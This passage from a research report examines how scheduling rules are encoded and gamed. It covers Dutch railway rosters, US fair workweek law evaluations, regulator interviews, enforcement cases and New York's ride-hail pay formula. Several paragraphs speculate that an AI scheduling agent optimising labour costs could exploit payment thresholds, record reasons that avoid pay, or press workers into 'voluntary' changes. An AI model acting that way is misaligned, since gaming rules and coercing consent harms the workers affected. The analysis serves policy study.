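The other reason is that a depot's average doesn't guarantee anything to an individual conductor. The 2022 study built personal rosters for 219 conductors at Utrecht over seven weeks, with limits on average duty length, attractive work and aggression. The depot's averages met all three limits, but when the optimizer ignored individual scores, between 28% and 35% of the rosters broke each limit. Adding penalties to steer work away from people who had already had too much of it reduced that share to between 3% and 24%.

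The depot limits may also be loose. Van Rossum gives the current cap on work with a high risk of aggression as an average of 50% per depot. In his data for 13 depots in autumn 2021, the averages ranged from 4% in Hengelo to 31% in Amsterdam, so the cap ruled out nothing that the railway was likely to do at these depots. Geography explains much of the difference between depots, but "sharing" here never meant equal exposure.

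NS has been considering a new process that would apply the rules to individuals and to the duties they actually work. Staff would first receive a roster of time windows, averaging about nine hours for a duty of about eight. The railway would fill in the exact work closer to the day. Van Rossum expects this to make rosters more reliable, because the windows would no longer change. The railway would also gain flexibility, but staff would have to keep about an extra hour free per duty.

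Van Rossum tested the idea on seven weeks of data from three regions, with up to 572 conductors in each. An optimizer built each duty for a particular person based on their past work, and penalised further sour work for anyone close to a limit. On average, 95.2% of staff met each of the four limits. He reports 86.7% for an alternative that first applied limits to whole depots and then exchanged duties between people, although his detailed results for that method average about 89%. Different people missed different limits, so only 82.8% of staff met all four under the optimizer that built duties for individuals.

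In the central region, individual scores clustered sharply just on the permitted side of each limit, because the penalty faded once a person was safely past it. At Amersfoort, where about half of the work had been on attractive trains, conductors ended up close to the 35% minimum, with a mix much like their Amsterdam colleagues'. This was partly intended, since the amount of attractive work is fixed and some conductors can get more only if others get less.

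Van Rossum chose the limits, using different ones for each region, so the works council had no part in this version of the specification. Some limits would be hard to meet near certain depots, such as Vlissingen, which is reachable only by double-decker trains, which conductors dislike because of the stairs. The tests also left out repetition, the complaint that had started the dispute. By May 2025 NS was using the method in simulations, and developers were building its main ideas into commercial planning software. Before NS could introduce the process on a large scale, the method still had to handle more of the rules, the differences between depots, and a national network with over 10,000 tasks a day.

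## Before-and-after studies of fair workweek laws

Unlike Netherlands Railways, which helped to write the rules in its scheduling program, most employers bound by fair workweek laws did not ask for them, and some business groups campaigned against them. San Francisco introduced the first in 2015, and eight other municipalities and the state of Oregon have followed. Researchers have since compared schedules, hours and jobs before and after the laws took effect. Their results help to show whether the practices that the laws regulate improved and whether employers compensated by making something else worse.

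### What the laws require

In *How Well is Fair Workweek Working*, Schneider and Harknett (2026) compare the ten laws and review the research on them, including several of their own studies. The laws mainly cover large retail and food chains. Nearly all require employers to post schedules 14 days ahead, although shops in New York need to give only three days' notice. An employer that changes the schedule after that owes the worker predictability pay. Most of the laws also let workers refuse a clopening (a closing shift followed by an opening shift the next day) and entitle them to extra pay if they accept one. Many contain an "access to hours" rule, under which an employer must offer spare hours to its current staff before it hires anyone new. The amounts of extra pay vary from law to law.

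| | Los Angeles, retail | New York, fast food | Philadelphia, retail, food and hospitality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late change of time | One hour's pay | $10 to $15 | One hour's pay |
| Shift cancelled or cut late | Half the pay for the lost hours | $20 to $75 | Half the pay for the lost hours |
| Rest that makes a shift a clopening | Less than 10 hours | Less than 11 hours | Less than 9 hours |
| Extra pay for a clopening | Half as much again | $100 | $40 |

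Most of these are priced rules, and the prices are modest. For the café that needs either three or five people on a Saturday, each late call-in costs an extra $16 at Los Angeles rates, so rostering three people and calling in two on busy days costs $272 on average. If the café instead rosters five and sends two home after 90 minutes on quiet days, it owes each of them $20, which is half the pay for the two and a half hours they lose. That raises the average cost from $280 to $300. Both options are cheaper than a fixed roster of five, which costs $320.

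The Los Angeles law also has exemptions, which Kwon and Raman list in the appendix to *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*. The employer owes nothing if the worker asked for the change, volunteered to cover for an absent colleague, or accepted spare hours under the access rule. It also owes nothing for extending a shift by 15 minutes or less.

The laws mostly regulate when an employer must announce a schedule, and much less what the schedule contains. Under most of them, an employer can change a worker's days, start times and total hours every week, as long as it posts the schedule two weeks ahead. The barista who lost her childcare because her days kept changing would get more warning, but her days could still change. The exception is New York's fast-food rules, which since 2021 have required employers to maintain regular schedules and not to cut a worker's hours by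 more than 15% without consent or a genuine economic reason.

### Comparing places with and without a law

The Los Angeles law took effect in April 2023, and the city's minimum wage rose three months later. Comparing only the city's schedules before and after would make it hard to separate the law's effects from those of the wage increase or a general change in retail. Most researchers therefore use difference-in-differences, a method that also tracks similar workers the law does not cover.

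Suppose that the share of workers with two weeks' notice rises from 45% to 62% in a city with a new law, and from 45% to 49% in similar cities without one. The second rise is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so the effect of the law is

(62 − 45) − (49 − 45) = 13 percentage points.

This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the law. Philadelphia's law began in April 2020 and Chicago's in July 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting shops and restaurants to different degrees in different places. The assumption is easier to defend for Los Angeles, where Kwon and Raman found no effect of the city's previous minimum-wage rise, in July 2022, on how much notice workers received.

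### More notice, more rest, but as many cancellations

*Fair Workweek Laws in the U.S.* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026) is the largest evaluation. It uses seven years of surveys, covering 87,123 hourly workers at large service-sector firms, to study the laws in Seattle, Oregon, New York, Philadelphia and Chicago. It compares workers in those places with workers in the same industries in places without such a law. Because the five laws began at different times, it makes a separate comparison for each and then combines them.

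The share of workers with at least two weeks' notice rose by 13 percentage points, and the share who had worked a clopening in the past month fell by 8 points. Late changes to shift times fell by 7 points according to Schneider and Harknett's review, and by 6 according to HR Dive, a trade publication. The researchers found no significant change in cancelled shifts, on-call shifts or usual weekly hours. They also did not find that employers had cut wages, paid leave or health insurance to make up for the cost.

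HR Dive reports that the 13-point increase was an improvement of about 29%, which implies that the share of covered workers getting at least two weeks' notice rose from roughly 45% to 58%. Around four in ten would then still be getting less notice than the law requires.

The survey recruited workers through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, so its sample is not random. That matters less for a comparison over time than for a single snapshot, provided the advertisements kept attracting the same kinds of people. A more serious limitation is that workers reported only whether something happened in the past month, not how often. A worker whose shifts moved once gives the same answer as one whose shifts moved six times, so the survey could miss a large rise or fall in how often shifts move.

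Cancellations did not fall, which is odd because most of the laws make employers pay more for cancelling a long shift than for moving it. One explanation is that employers often do not pay. According to Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers’ and managers’ experiences with Fair Workweek laws can inform enforcement*, fewer than a third of covered workers who were sent home early reported getting partial pay for the lost hours, about the same share as at workplaces without a law. If the café paid only one in three of the people it sent home, sending them home would cost $287 on average instead of $300.

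Two studies of the Los Angeles law reached different results on rest between shifts. Bruey and colleagues (2026), whose results appear in Schneider and Harknett's review, surveyed 1,478 retail workers in California and estimated that the law cut the share working clopenings by 32 percentage points. Kwon and Raman found no change in the scheduling records of seven retail chains. The survey counted workers who had at least one clopening in a month, while the records counted pairs of shifts less than ten hours apart. But the survey estimate is also four times the average for the other five laws, and the survey had few covered workers and large margins of error, so the records are the better guide, at least for the seven chains.

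The improvements seem to have made a difference to workers' lives, although only two studies have examined this. In Schneider and Harknett's earlier work on Seattle, the share of workers who slept well rose by 11 percentage points and the share in material hardship fell by 10, with no significant change in psychological distress. Ananat, Gassman-Pines and Fitz-Henley (2022), in *The Effects of the Emeryville Fair Workweek Ordinance on the Daily Lives*, found that parents in the small Californian city had less trouble sleeping after its law took effect.

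### Why New York gained more than Philadelphia

Cities varied widely around the 13-point average. Harvard Kennedy School, where Schneider works, reports that the share of workers with two weeks' notice rose by 25 points in New York and by only 5 in Philadelphia. In Chicago, changed or cancelled shifts became slightly more common and workers' weekly hours fell slightly.

The researchers attribute New York's result to strong enforcement and high penalties. The city has brought the most prominent cases and won the largest settlements. It accepts confidential complaints and can investigate without a complaint. In Los Angeles, a worker must notify the employer in writing and allow 15 days to correct the violation before complaining to the city. Most enforcement offices are underfunded, and Equitable Growth's *How Are Workers Experiencing Fair Workweek Laws* warns that without enough staff they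 cannot investigate on their own initiative.

Enforcement is a plausible explanation, but five places are too few to separate its effect from those of their other differences. Philadelphia's law began during the pandemic, and the city did not fully enforce it until June 2021. New York's law dates from 2017 and charges fixed sums regardless of a worker's wage.

*How are Municipal Level Fair Workweek Laws Playing Out on the Ground* (Lambert, Henly and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,781 workers in and around Seattle, New York and Chicago, also gives a less favourable picture of New York. The odds of getting two weeks' notice were 26% higher for covered workers than for uncovered workers nearby, but Seattle accounted for most of this difference. Most covered workers in New York and Chicago still had less than two weeks' notice. Both findings could be right if workers in New York started far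 behind their neighbours, but the survey has no data from before the laws to show whether they did. It is therefore better evidence of how many workers still lack notice than of what the laws achieved.

A union can probably enforce the same terms better than a city office can, because a steward in the workplace can see when a payment is missing from a colleague's payslip. Identical clauses in a collective agreement may therefore have larger effects than these laws did.

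### Predictable schedules that still change every week

Shift records give the clearest evidence of what the laws do not change. Kwon and Raman, in *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*, found that the share of shifts with less than 14 days' notice fell from 49.9% to 34.8% at the seven chains in Los Angeles, and average notice rose by 1.3 days. But shift start times became no more regular, and workers' hours varied just as much from week to week as before.

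An earlier 2023 version of the study covered three chains in Los Angeles, Chicago and Philadelphia and found a similar result. Advance notice increased by 35% in Chicago and by 6% in the other two cities, but workers' days and start times did not become steadier in any of the three cities.

This is roughly what the theory of constraints predicts. A notice rule restricts when the employer announces a roster, and everything else about the roster still follows customer demand. The unregulated practices did not get worse, so this is not evidence of displacement. Kwon and Raman also found no evidence that the chains in Los Angeles cut hours or opening times, hired fewer people, lost more staff or relied more on part-timers.

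The gain in notice was about four percentage points smaller for part-time workers than for full-time ones. Kwon and Raman suggest this may be because shops need part-timers as a reserve for busy days, or because people short of money agree more readily to "voluntary" late changes, which are exempt from predictability pay. The records do not show who asked for a change or whether the employer paid for it.

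The 2023 version reported one possible side effect, a 12% fall in hiring in Philadelphia. Kwon and Raman removed Philadelphia and Chicago from the published version because reviewers worried that the pandemic had distorted the results. Even if the fall was real, it would be hard to classify as harm. The access rule is supposed to make employers offer hours to existing staff before recruiting, so some reduction in hiring would show that the rule was working.

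### Where an employer could move the cost

Pickens and Sojourner (2025), in *Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Labor Market Outcomes*, work out in a mathematical model how a cost-minimising employer would respond. The employer has N workers on its books and rosters n of them for each shift. The other N − n form a bench that it can call on at short notice. It learns how many people it needs only after it has set the roster. In simplified form, it chooses n and N to minimise

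d × (expected number sent home) + a × (expected number called in) + s × (probability of being short-staffed) + hiring costs,

where d is the penalty for cancelling someone's shift, a is the penalty for adding one, and s is the cost of having too few staff.

If d rises, the employer rosters fewer people per shift and keeps a larger bench. More people then share fewer scheduled hours, so each gets less work. A penalty meant to protect workers from cancelled shifts can therefore leave more of them waiting for a call. If a rises, the employer rosters more people per shift and keeps a smaller bench. The access rule has the same effect as raising a, because the employer must give spare hours to existing staff before adding to the bench.

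New York's fast-food law makes employers pay $20 to $75 for removing hours but only $10 to $15 for adding them. The penalty for removing hours should therefore have the greater effect, although the access rule works against it. A union that wants to discourage both practices would have to set the two penalties together, because raising only one changes whether the employer prefers to schedule too many hours or too few.

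The model predicts that the number of workers and the average hours per worker move in opposite directions. Pickens and Sojourner could test only the effect on the number of workers, using official employment figures up to the end of 2019. They compared fast-food restaurants in New York with those in other counties, weighting the counties so that their earlier employment trends matched New York's. Their preferred estimate is that the law raised employment by about 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4% to 3.7%, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely.

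The lack of an effect on jobs could mean that a larger bench and the access rule cancelled each other out. Pickens and Sojourner think it more likely that neither had much effect. They found no effect on employment in Oregon, where the law has no access rule, or in New York's shops, where the law has neither an access rule nor the same penalties. They name weak enforcement or compliance as one possible reason, but this fits poorly with New York's reputation for enforcing its law best.

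### Longer days, shorter weeks and different people

Emeryville provides the best evidence that employers changed something the law did not regulate. Ananat and colleagues collected daily reports from parents of young children who worked in the city's shops and restaurants, some at firms too small for the law to cover. On any given day, covered parents became 4 percentage points less likely to experience a schedule change. They also worked fewer but longer days, so their total hours stayed about the same.

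The law could have encouraged employers to schedule fewer, longer shifts, because they owe an hour's pay for a late change of time however long the shift is, and fewer shifts leave fewer to change. It is less clear whether this left parents worse off. A longer shift may end after the nursery closes, but working one day less saves a journey and a day's childcare. The parents slept better overall. The study followed only 96 people, and its long-term comparison used 78 of them, so it gives reason to look for the same pattern elsewhere but doesn't prove that the pattern is common.

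Yelowitz (2022), in *Predictive Scheduling Laws Do Not Promote Full-Time Work*, makes the strongest claim that these laws displace full-time work. Using a national household survey from 2014 to 2020, he estimates that laws in San Francisco, Seattle, New York and Oregon raised the share of retail, hotel and restaurant workers in part-time jobs by 9.2 percentage points. People who wanted full-time work accounted for 6.3 of those points. He argues that employers cautiously schedule fewer people when they are unsure of demand. He found no effect in other industries, where the laws should have had none.

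The survey usefully asks people why they work part-time, but it identifies covered workers poorly. It records where people live rather than where they work. When Yelowitz left out the suburbs to reduce this problem, the estimate rose to 10.3 points. The results by employer size are harder to explain. The laws target large employers, which employed only about half of the workers in these industries. If the laws affected only those workers, part-time work among them would have had to rise by about 18 points to produce the average increase. But the estimate fell to 7.6 points when Yelowitz looked only at firms with at least 500 employees. He suggests that workers misreport the size of their firm, or that smaller firms copied larger ones.

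His margins of error are also doubtful. He calculated them by treating each state as a single group, but the data come from about five states, too few for this method to be reliable. The Employment Policies Institute, which published his earlier reports on such laws, supported the study.

Kwon and Raman's records suggest otherwise. At the chains in Los Angeles, their estimates rule out an increase of more than about 3 points in part-timers' share of working time and shifts. The Los Angeles law is not one of the four that Yelowitz studied, but the records identify exactly which shops were covered. For Oregon, HR Dive reports that an analysis by the Illinois Economic Policy Institute and a University of Illinois project found that involuntary part-time work fell faster there than in other states, though a comparison of state trends cannot establish that the law caused this. Still, a rise of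 9 points looks improbable given the other results, including Schneider and colleagues' finding that usual weekly hours did not change. Some places may have had a smaller shift towards part-time work, and Chicago's slight loss of hours may be an example.

Averages can also stay the same while employers change whom they hire. In Gruber's (2026) study of Oregon, as Schneider and Harknett summarise it, total employment and hours in the affected industries did not change. But in some versions of the analysis, men's employment, hours and earnings rose slightly while women's fell, especially among new hires. Managers may have expected men to be easier to schedule two weeks ahead, or more willing to put up with unlawful late changes. The result needs confirmation, partly because the data include some salaried workers whom the law does not cover.

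A later New York law had similarly uneven effects. In 2021 the city protected fast-food workers from dismissal without just cause after their first 30 days. In a separate study, Pickens and Sojourner report that the law had no effect on the labour market as a whole but made it harder for younger workers to find stable employment. A scheduling clause protects people who already have a job, so a union that wants to detect similar harm to job seekers would have to monitor the employer's hiring as well as its rosters.

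### What the scheduling software was doing

Kwon and Raman know how each chain's software makes schedules because all seven chains used the same commercial AI tool. Employment statistics and worker surveys do not record this information. The tool forecasts demand and drafts weekly schedules three to four weeks ahead, and managers then edit the drafts. When the law took effect, none of the chains changed the tool's algorithm, its forecasts or how far ahead it planned.

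The tool was therefore already finishing its drafts before the 14-day deadline. Short notice came from managers' later edits, and the law worked by changing what managers did. Kwon and Raman estimate that notice was about 9% shorter in months when a store's managers made twice as many edits, a difference about as large as the law's whole effect on notice. Part of the link between edits and notice is automatic, because they count notice from the last edit to a shift.

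The absence of displacement in Los Angeles thus shows how managers responded to a new charge while the optimizer ran as before. A busy manager may avoid late changes because the paperwork is a nuisance, or may never learn which ones are free. A program that includes the charges in its objective would calculate the cost of every possible change and make each one that saved more than it cost. On a quiet day, it could save almost five hours' wages by cutting 14 minutes from each of twenty shifts, which a human manager would rarely find worth the trouble. Los Angeles requires partial pay only for cuts of at least 15 minutes, so the employer might owe nothing, unless the city treated the earlier finish as a change of time.

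A more capable system could also follow the law better than managers have. It could post every schedule on time, keep the required records and pay what the employer owes without waiting for a complaint. An agent that took over the schedule edits might avoid many late changes by forecasting demand more accurately. Which of these effects would dominate depends on what the employer tells the system to minimise, and none of the studies varied that.

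Patchy compliance may also have kept displacement low, since an employer that can ignore a rule has little reason to find a way around it. If that were the main explanation, displacement should be greatest where enforcement is strongest. The evidence so far gives this little support, because fast-food jobs in New York did not fall and the reported loss of hours was in Chicago. A better test would compare chains that build a law's charges into their scheduling software with chains that leave compliance to their managers. It would track start times, shift lengths and hiring as well as notice.

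## Interviews on how scheduling rules are coded into software

Compliance at the Los Angeles chains depended on managers, but many software vendors promise that their programs will help. Lynn and colleagues reviewed 38 scheduling products. Vendors advertised features for complying with labour law for 32 of them, and named specific provisions of fair workweek laws for 23. One vendor offered a compliance guarantee. None of the vendors' websites explained how the software applied the rules.

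The researchers interviewed 38 people between November 2022 and August 2023: eight regulators, six lawyers who defend employers, four worker advocates, seven managers and thirteen workers. Two of the lawyers also represented software vendors. The researchers looked for people who had experience with scheduling software and found some through earlier interviewees, so the study is a good guide to what can go wrong but not to how often it does. Interviewees described events from memory, and several of the most striking examples come from a single regulator. The researchers did not interview vendors or developers and had no access to the products' code.

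### From the law to the screen

After a city adopts a fair workweek law, its enforcement agency writes detailed rules and informal guidance. Software vendors use these to work out what their products must do, and programmers write the code. Employers choose a product, often with their lawyers' help, and managers use it to plan and change shifts. If the agency later investigates, it relies heavily on the software's records.

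Defence lawyers complained that the guidance covered the easy cases and left out the ones programmers needed. In one such case, a worker asks to go home early, and her manager agrees and pays her for the whole shift. She is better off, but the software may record this as a late change by the employer, and one lawyer was unsure whether the employer then owed her extra pay. Another lawyer could not tell vendors where to put the rule that employers must offer spare shifts to current staff before hiring, because hiring and scheduling are in different parts of the software. A program has to do something even when a lawyer would answer "it depends", so developers used their own judgement or asked the employer's staff.

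Clear instructions could also change as people passed them on. One lawyer described a "game of telephone" in which a rule went from the lawyers to the operations staff to the coders and back. A regulator had seen vendors take advice on local scheduling law from a payroll accountant in another state, so they got no legal advice about consent. Vendors often didn't consult the people who knew the law until an investigation had found a fault in their code.

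Software vendors also had little commercial reason to get local scheduling rules right. Few places have such laws, and regulators doubted that losing customers there would hurt a vendor much. One regulator said that no software company would write something special for Hoboken, a small city in New Jersey. A defence lawyer disagreed in part, having seen one vendor get ahead of its competitors by adapting early. A collective agreement for a single firm would cover an even smaller market than Hoboken, so a union may have to make the employer responsible for getting the software adapted. An agreement for a whole industry, like the Swedish one for hotels and restaurants, gives vendors a much stronger reason to adapt.

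The products that reached workplaces differed widely. One manager had to check every rule by hand, and a worker at the same company said the software let colleagues take shifts with too little rest between them. Another manager had expected the software to produce lawful schedules automatically, but it could not detect violations. A third used a program that marked short rests with a small warning triangle but still let her post the roster. She sometimes overlooked the triangle and wished the program blocked such rosters instead. She said it flagged rests of less than eight hours. If she remembered correctly, that threshold was too low, because the fair workweek laws that regulate rest set the limit at nine to eleven hours.

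These failures can all happen without anyone looking for a loophole. One regulator recalled a family who ran a franchise and asked the parent company to recommend software that would keep them within the law. The family used the recommended product and still broke the law, and one of them cried on the phone after hearing about the violations.

### Waivers, reason codes and ticked boxes

Other failures look more like specification gaming. A worker's request or consent can waive the extra pay for a late change, so software has to record who wanted the change and whether the worker agreed to it.

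One regulator helped vendors build a feature for workers who stay more than 15 minutes past the end of a shift. The first screen asked workers to waive their extra pay. Only those who declined saw a second screen, where they could accept the money. When the developers pointed out that every option was there, the regulator replied, "Well, that's cheating." The regulator also said that consent screens were often full of legal jargon, so workers who had trouble reading them needed a manager to tell them which button to press.

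Other systems let the manager choose a reason for each change from a list, and a regulator had seen managers pick whichever one avoided the payment. If a manager sends a barista home because the afternoon is quiet but enters "employee request", the software correctly calculates from this false information that the café owes her nothing.

Ticked boxes caused a similar problem in Seattle, where a worker's consent exempts the employer from the extra pay only if the two have discussed the change one to one. A regulator said workers never reported having such a conversation, but the software applied the exemption because somebody had signed next to a box.

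Some evasion did not show up in the records. One regulator described managers who posted the schedule on time but told staff not to count on it. A program that checked only the posting date would not detect this.

The worker advocates said managers had an incentive to do this, because lower labour costs improved their performance figures and their pay. Managers said inflexible staffing limits left them little choice. Either way, the pressure on managers resembles the objective an employer might give an AI agent.

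Some managers break scheduling laws by mistake. *U.S. workers' and managers' experiences with Fair Workweek laws* (Lambert and Henly, 2025) draws on four rounds of interviews with managers at 139 shops and restaurants in Seattle between 2017 and 2022. Several managers thought they gave two weeks' notice because they posted two weekly schedules at a time, although the first week began only a few days later. Many also believed they owed nothing to workers who volunteered to go home early when a manager asked.

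The distinction matters because each kind of failure needs a different remedy. The remedies in this table are suggestions and do not come from a trial.

| What happened | Main cause | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The first screen offered only the waiver | Software design | Pay the extra money unless the worker actively gives it up, and show both choices together |
| The manager chose a reason that avoided payment | Manager's conduct, which the design made easy | Let the worker see and dispute the reason |
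| Somebody ticked the consent box without a conversation | Both | Ask a sample of workers what happened |
| The manager posted two weeks at once, days before the first | Misunderstanding | Have the software count the days of notice for every shift |
| The manager asked for volunteers to leave and paid them nothing | Misunderstanding | Have the software pay for the lost hours automatically |

Software can help with the last two. Lambert and Henly found that companies were most likely to keep complying when they had changed their scheduling and payroll systems to monitor compliance automatically, because the checks continued despite manager turnover. Regulators told Lynn and colleagues that electronic records could also expose managers who had evaded the rules by altering workers' clock-in times.

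An AI agent that replaced the manager would remove some of these weaknesses and make others worse. It would be less likely to miscount fourteen days, and it could read the law directly instead of relying on a chain of lawyers and coders. But the same agent would decide on the change, ask for consent and enter the reason. If its objective is to cut labour costs, somebody else should control the record of who asked for each change.

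### Consent during a busy shift

Defence lawyers thought some consent rules were unworkable. New York's law requires a worker's consent to extra time before or when it starts. One lawyer said that if a queue has formed at the counter, nobody will take a worker off the till to log her agreement, because that would add to the delay. Managers may also be busy or away when a worker's consent is needed. Another lawyer, who represented a vendor, considered this an operational problem that better technology would not solve.

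That vendor had tried asking employees who clocked out early to choose from a menu whether they or their manager had requested the change. Regulators rejected the menu because they thought requiring a reason was inherently coercive. They had some grounds, since a worker may fear the consequences of naming her manager. But the employer needs some way to show that a worker left at her own request, and the regulators' objection leaves it few options.

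Employers also had trouble proving consent, even when workers had given it. Many systems record a ticked box instead of a handwritten signature, and a lawyer said workers often did not remember agreeing or claimed that somebody had falsified their consent. Good records could help an honest employer. One lawyer believed that showing a city how a client had used compliance software had led to lower demands and settlements.

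Lambert and colleagues' three-city survey suggests that conversations without records are common too. Among workers covered by the laws whose manager had extended a shift, 73% said the manager had asked whether they were willing to stay, but only 38% said anyone documented their agreement beforehand. For added or moved shifts, the figures were 64% and 47%. The presence or absence of a record is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone asked the worker.

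### What happens to workers who refuse

A real conversation and an accurate record do not guarantee that a worker consented freely. In the same survey, 87% of covered workers said a manager had asked them in the past three months to work extra or different hours. Of those, 51% had refused at least once, compared with 44% of nearby workers not covered by such a law. The laws may have made refusing somewhat easier.

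The laws did not make refusing safe. Of the covered workers who had refused, 85% reported at least one bad consequence, compared with 76% of workers the laws did not cover. More than a third of the workers who refused said they got fewer hours or worse shifts in the following weeks, and more than a quarter got extra or harder tasks. Among covered workers, 88% thought agreeing made them more likely to get the hours and shifts they wanted. Only 60% said a manager had told them they could refuse.

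The survey used paid online panels, which do not represent all workers in these cities, and the gap between 85% and 76% may reflect who took part. Workers also can't always know why their hours fell. But the two groups gave such similar accounts of the penalties and rewards that the legal right to refuse seems to have changed the underlying bargain very little. Lambert and Henly found, however, that many managers described enticing workers to accept changes and still considered the agreement entirely voluntary.

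An agent could reproduce this pressure without aiming to punish anyone. To fill the roster more easily, it might learn to offer the best shifts to people who usually accept changes, which would leave worse shifts for those who refused. It could also ask the whole staff in seconds and keep asking until somebody agreed. In Seattle, a worker who responds to a group message and covers for an absent colleague gets no extra pay, so a program that could choose how to ask could save the employer money by messaging everyone.

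New York's fast-food law removes much of this incentive. An employer that asks for extra or different hours owes the extra pay even if the worker is happy to accept. Equitable Growth recommends that other cities also restrict their exemptions, partly because complicated ones are hard for managers to apply and for officials to enforce. The survey cannot show whether New York's approach works better. It included only 26 covered fast-food workers there whose manager had added or changed hours, and 54% of them said they got the extra pay.

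### Why some regulators kept the rules vague

Some gaps in the guidance were deliberate. Regulators told Lynn and colleagues that they wanted to help employers comply, but feared that detailed answers would also show companies the loopholes. One agency did not publish its compliance guide because it did not want to teach employers "here's how you don't break the law". Another regulator answered difficult questions privately, by telephone or email. A third withheld details to keep the agency's discretion over enforcement.

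Their worry is reasonable. An honest programmer can learn exactly what to code from a published threshold, but one trying to minimise costs can also learn how far they can go without a penalty. Uncertainty can make people careful, as the parents in Haifa were before the day-care centres set a fine for late pickups.

But a vague rule has to be made exact before software can apply it, and if the agency does not supply a threshold, the vendor will choose one. The vendor's customers are employers, and workers are unlikely to see the number. Vagueness also deters programs less than people, because a program does not account for the risk that an agency will disapprove unless somebody includes that risk in its objective. Another drawback of private answers is that they help only the companies that ask.

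Vague rules also caused trouble for the regulators. Most of the laws require employers to give new workers a good-faith estimate of their hours, but many do not specify how far the actual schedule may differ from it. One regulator "never knew what to do with" the estimates employers handed over, and another called the requirement "too slippery" to enforce. New York and Seattle do set thresholds for the difference, of 15% and 30% respectively.

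The interviews do not show whether deliberate vagueness reduced gaming. The parties to a collective agreement have an easier choice than a city does, because they can write an exact number for the software and add a clause against arrangements made mainly to avoid it. The program would apply the number, and an arbitrator could apply the clause.

### What two cities found in employers' records

New York's 15% limit proved useful in its investigation of Starbucks. According to New York City's *Mayor Adams, DCWP Announce $38 Million Settlement With Starbucks* (2025), the investigation began in 2022 with dozens of complaints about a few coffee shops. The city collected reports from hundreds of employees, obtained data from the company and found the same violations elsewhere, so it extended the investigation to every Starbucks in the city. It found more than 500,000 violations at over 300 shops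 since 2021. Most employees had never received a regular schedule, and the company had routinely cut workers' hours by more than 15%. The company had also hired new people while refusing extra shifts to existing staff.

A worker can notice that her own hours have fallen, but only the company's data could show that hours were falling across the city. The case also required complaints and testimony, and it took about three years.

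Starbucks agreed to pay $38.9 million, of which $35.5 million went to workers. The total comes to less than $78 per violation. The law sets charges of $20 to $75 for cutting a shift late, so breaking the rules may have cost Starbucks little more than obeying them would have. The comparison is rough because many of the violations, such as the missing regular schedules, had no fixed price, and the settlement excludes the company's legal costs and the damage to its reputation. Still, it suggests that if penalties are low, enforcement can turn a binding rule into one that employers can pay to break.

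A smaller case in Seattle concerned information that reason codes are meant to record. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards (2025) alleged that McMenamins, a pub company, had not always paid workers at one of its pubs for late schedule changes. The company had also failed to document whether it or the employee had started a change, and had sometimes not recorded whether an exception to the extra pay applied. It settled for about $91,000, shared among 131 workers. Neither city's account mentions what the scheduling software did, so these cases show what can be learned from an employer's records but not whether the software's design contributed to the problems.

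Missing records can help employers or workers. A worker advocate told Lynn and colleagues that employers treated a lack of data as proof that nothing was wrong, while a regulator said that when an employer had no proof, the agency could sometimes settle the matter quickly. A union could address this in advance with a clause that presumes the employer made every late change unless reliable evidence shows otherwise.

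Whoever receives the data also has to be able to use it. Investigators described schedules that did not match timesheets, workers whose names varied between systems, and consent records without times. Some investigators had to rely on samples and estimates. New York has since set up a division of data scientists to speed up its investigations, according to *NYC Announces Historic $115M DoorDash Settlement for 260,000 Delivery Workers* (2026). Few unions could match that, so a right to the data would be much more useful if it came with money for an analyst or a requirement that the employer supply the data in a usable form.

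### When staff presume that the system is right

Challenging a schedule is harder if everyone assumes it is correct. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems at work. For five of them, the system had what the researchers call a manager role, meaning it directed their work or made recommendations that people were expected to follow. Two of the five were crew members at a chain with automated scheduling, and the others were a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply-chain analyst.

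The researchers found that the systems' outputs carried a "presumption of correctness". People had to explain departing from an output more than following it. The recruiting director said that once the recommendation appeared, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". At the chain, someone came in weekly to check that staff were following the system.

This seems inconsistent with managers clicking past warning triangles and choosing false reasons. Both can be true if a system has as much authority as the employer gives it. The chain sent someone to enforce the assignments, but nobody stopped the manager who overlooked a short rest. If an employer adopts an AI agent, staff could therefore defer to the agent's schedules while supervisors ignore its warnings about the agreement.

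One crew member wanted to know why the same colleague was "always, always at the bar". The colleague might have been the fastest, or there might have been another reason, but an explanation of one day's assignment would not show which. Lee and colleagues conclude that workers must be able to see and contest patterns over time. A grievance about a single shift would miss such a pattern, so a union would need several months of assignments for the whole staff.

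The same crew member also missed talking to managers and colleagues, which happened much less after the system arrived. Those conversations had been a way to ask for exceptions and learn how the workplace ran. Losing them would weaken both past practice and the first step of a grievance.

Five people in such different jobs can't show how common any of this is. None of them described working under an agent as independent as Luna or Mona, and the crew members' experience may have resulted as much from the chain's close supervision as from its software. One crew member also said that staff followed the system for a while after each round of nagging, then went back to doing what they wanted.

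## Case reports of workarounds of pay and hours formulas

A manager who enters a false reason for a late change has broken the rule, but in 2024 Uber and Lyft found a way to hold down New York drivers' pay without falsifying anything. They changed a number that the city's pay formula took from their own apps. A decade earlier, American employers had a similar opportunity when a new law tied health insurance to an average of 30 working hours a week. Public authorities set both rules, but union contracts also contain pay formulas and hours thresholds.

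### How New York pays drivers for waiting

Uber and Lyft treat their drivers as independent contractors and pay them by the trip, so time between trips would ordinarily earn nothing. The city's minimum, in force since February 2019, pays for that time indirectly. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) explains the formula:

minimum pay for a trip = (miles × rate per mile + minutes × rate per minute) ÷ utilisation rate.

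The utilisation rate is the time all drivers spend with passengers divided by the time they spend logged in to the apps. The economists who assessed the formula in 2018 expected it to make companies keep drivers busier, mainly by recruiting fewer new ones and partly by arranging more shared rides. The companies kept recruiting for years, and shared rides fell by about 95%. A company can also raise the rate by stopping idle drivers from logging in.

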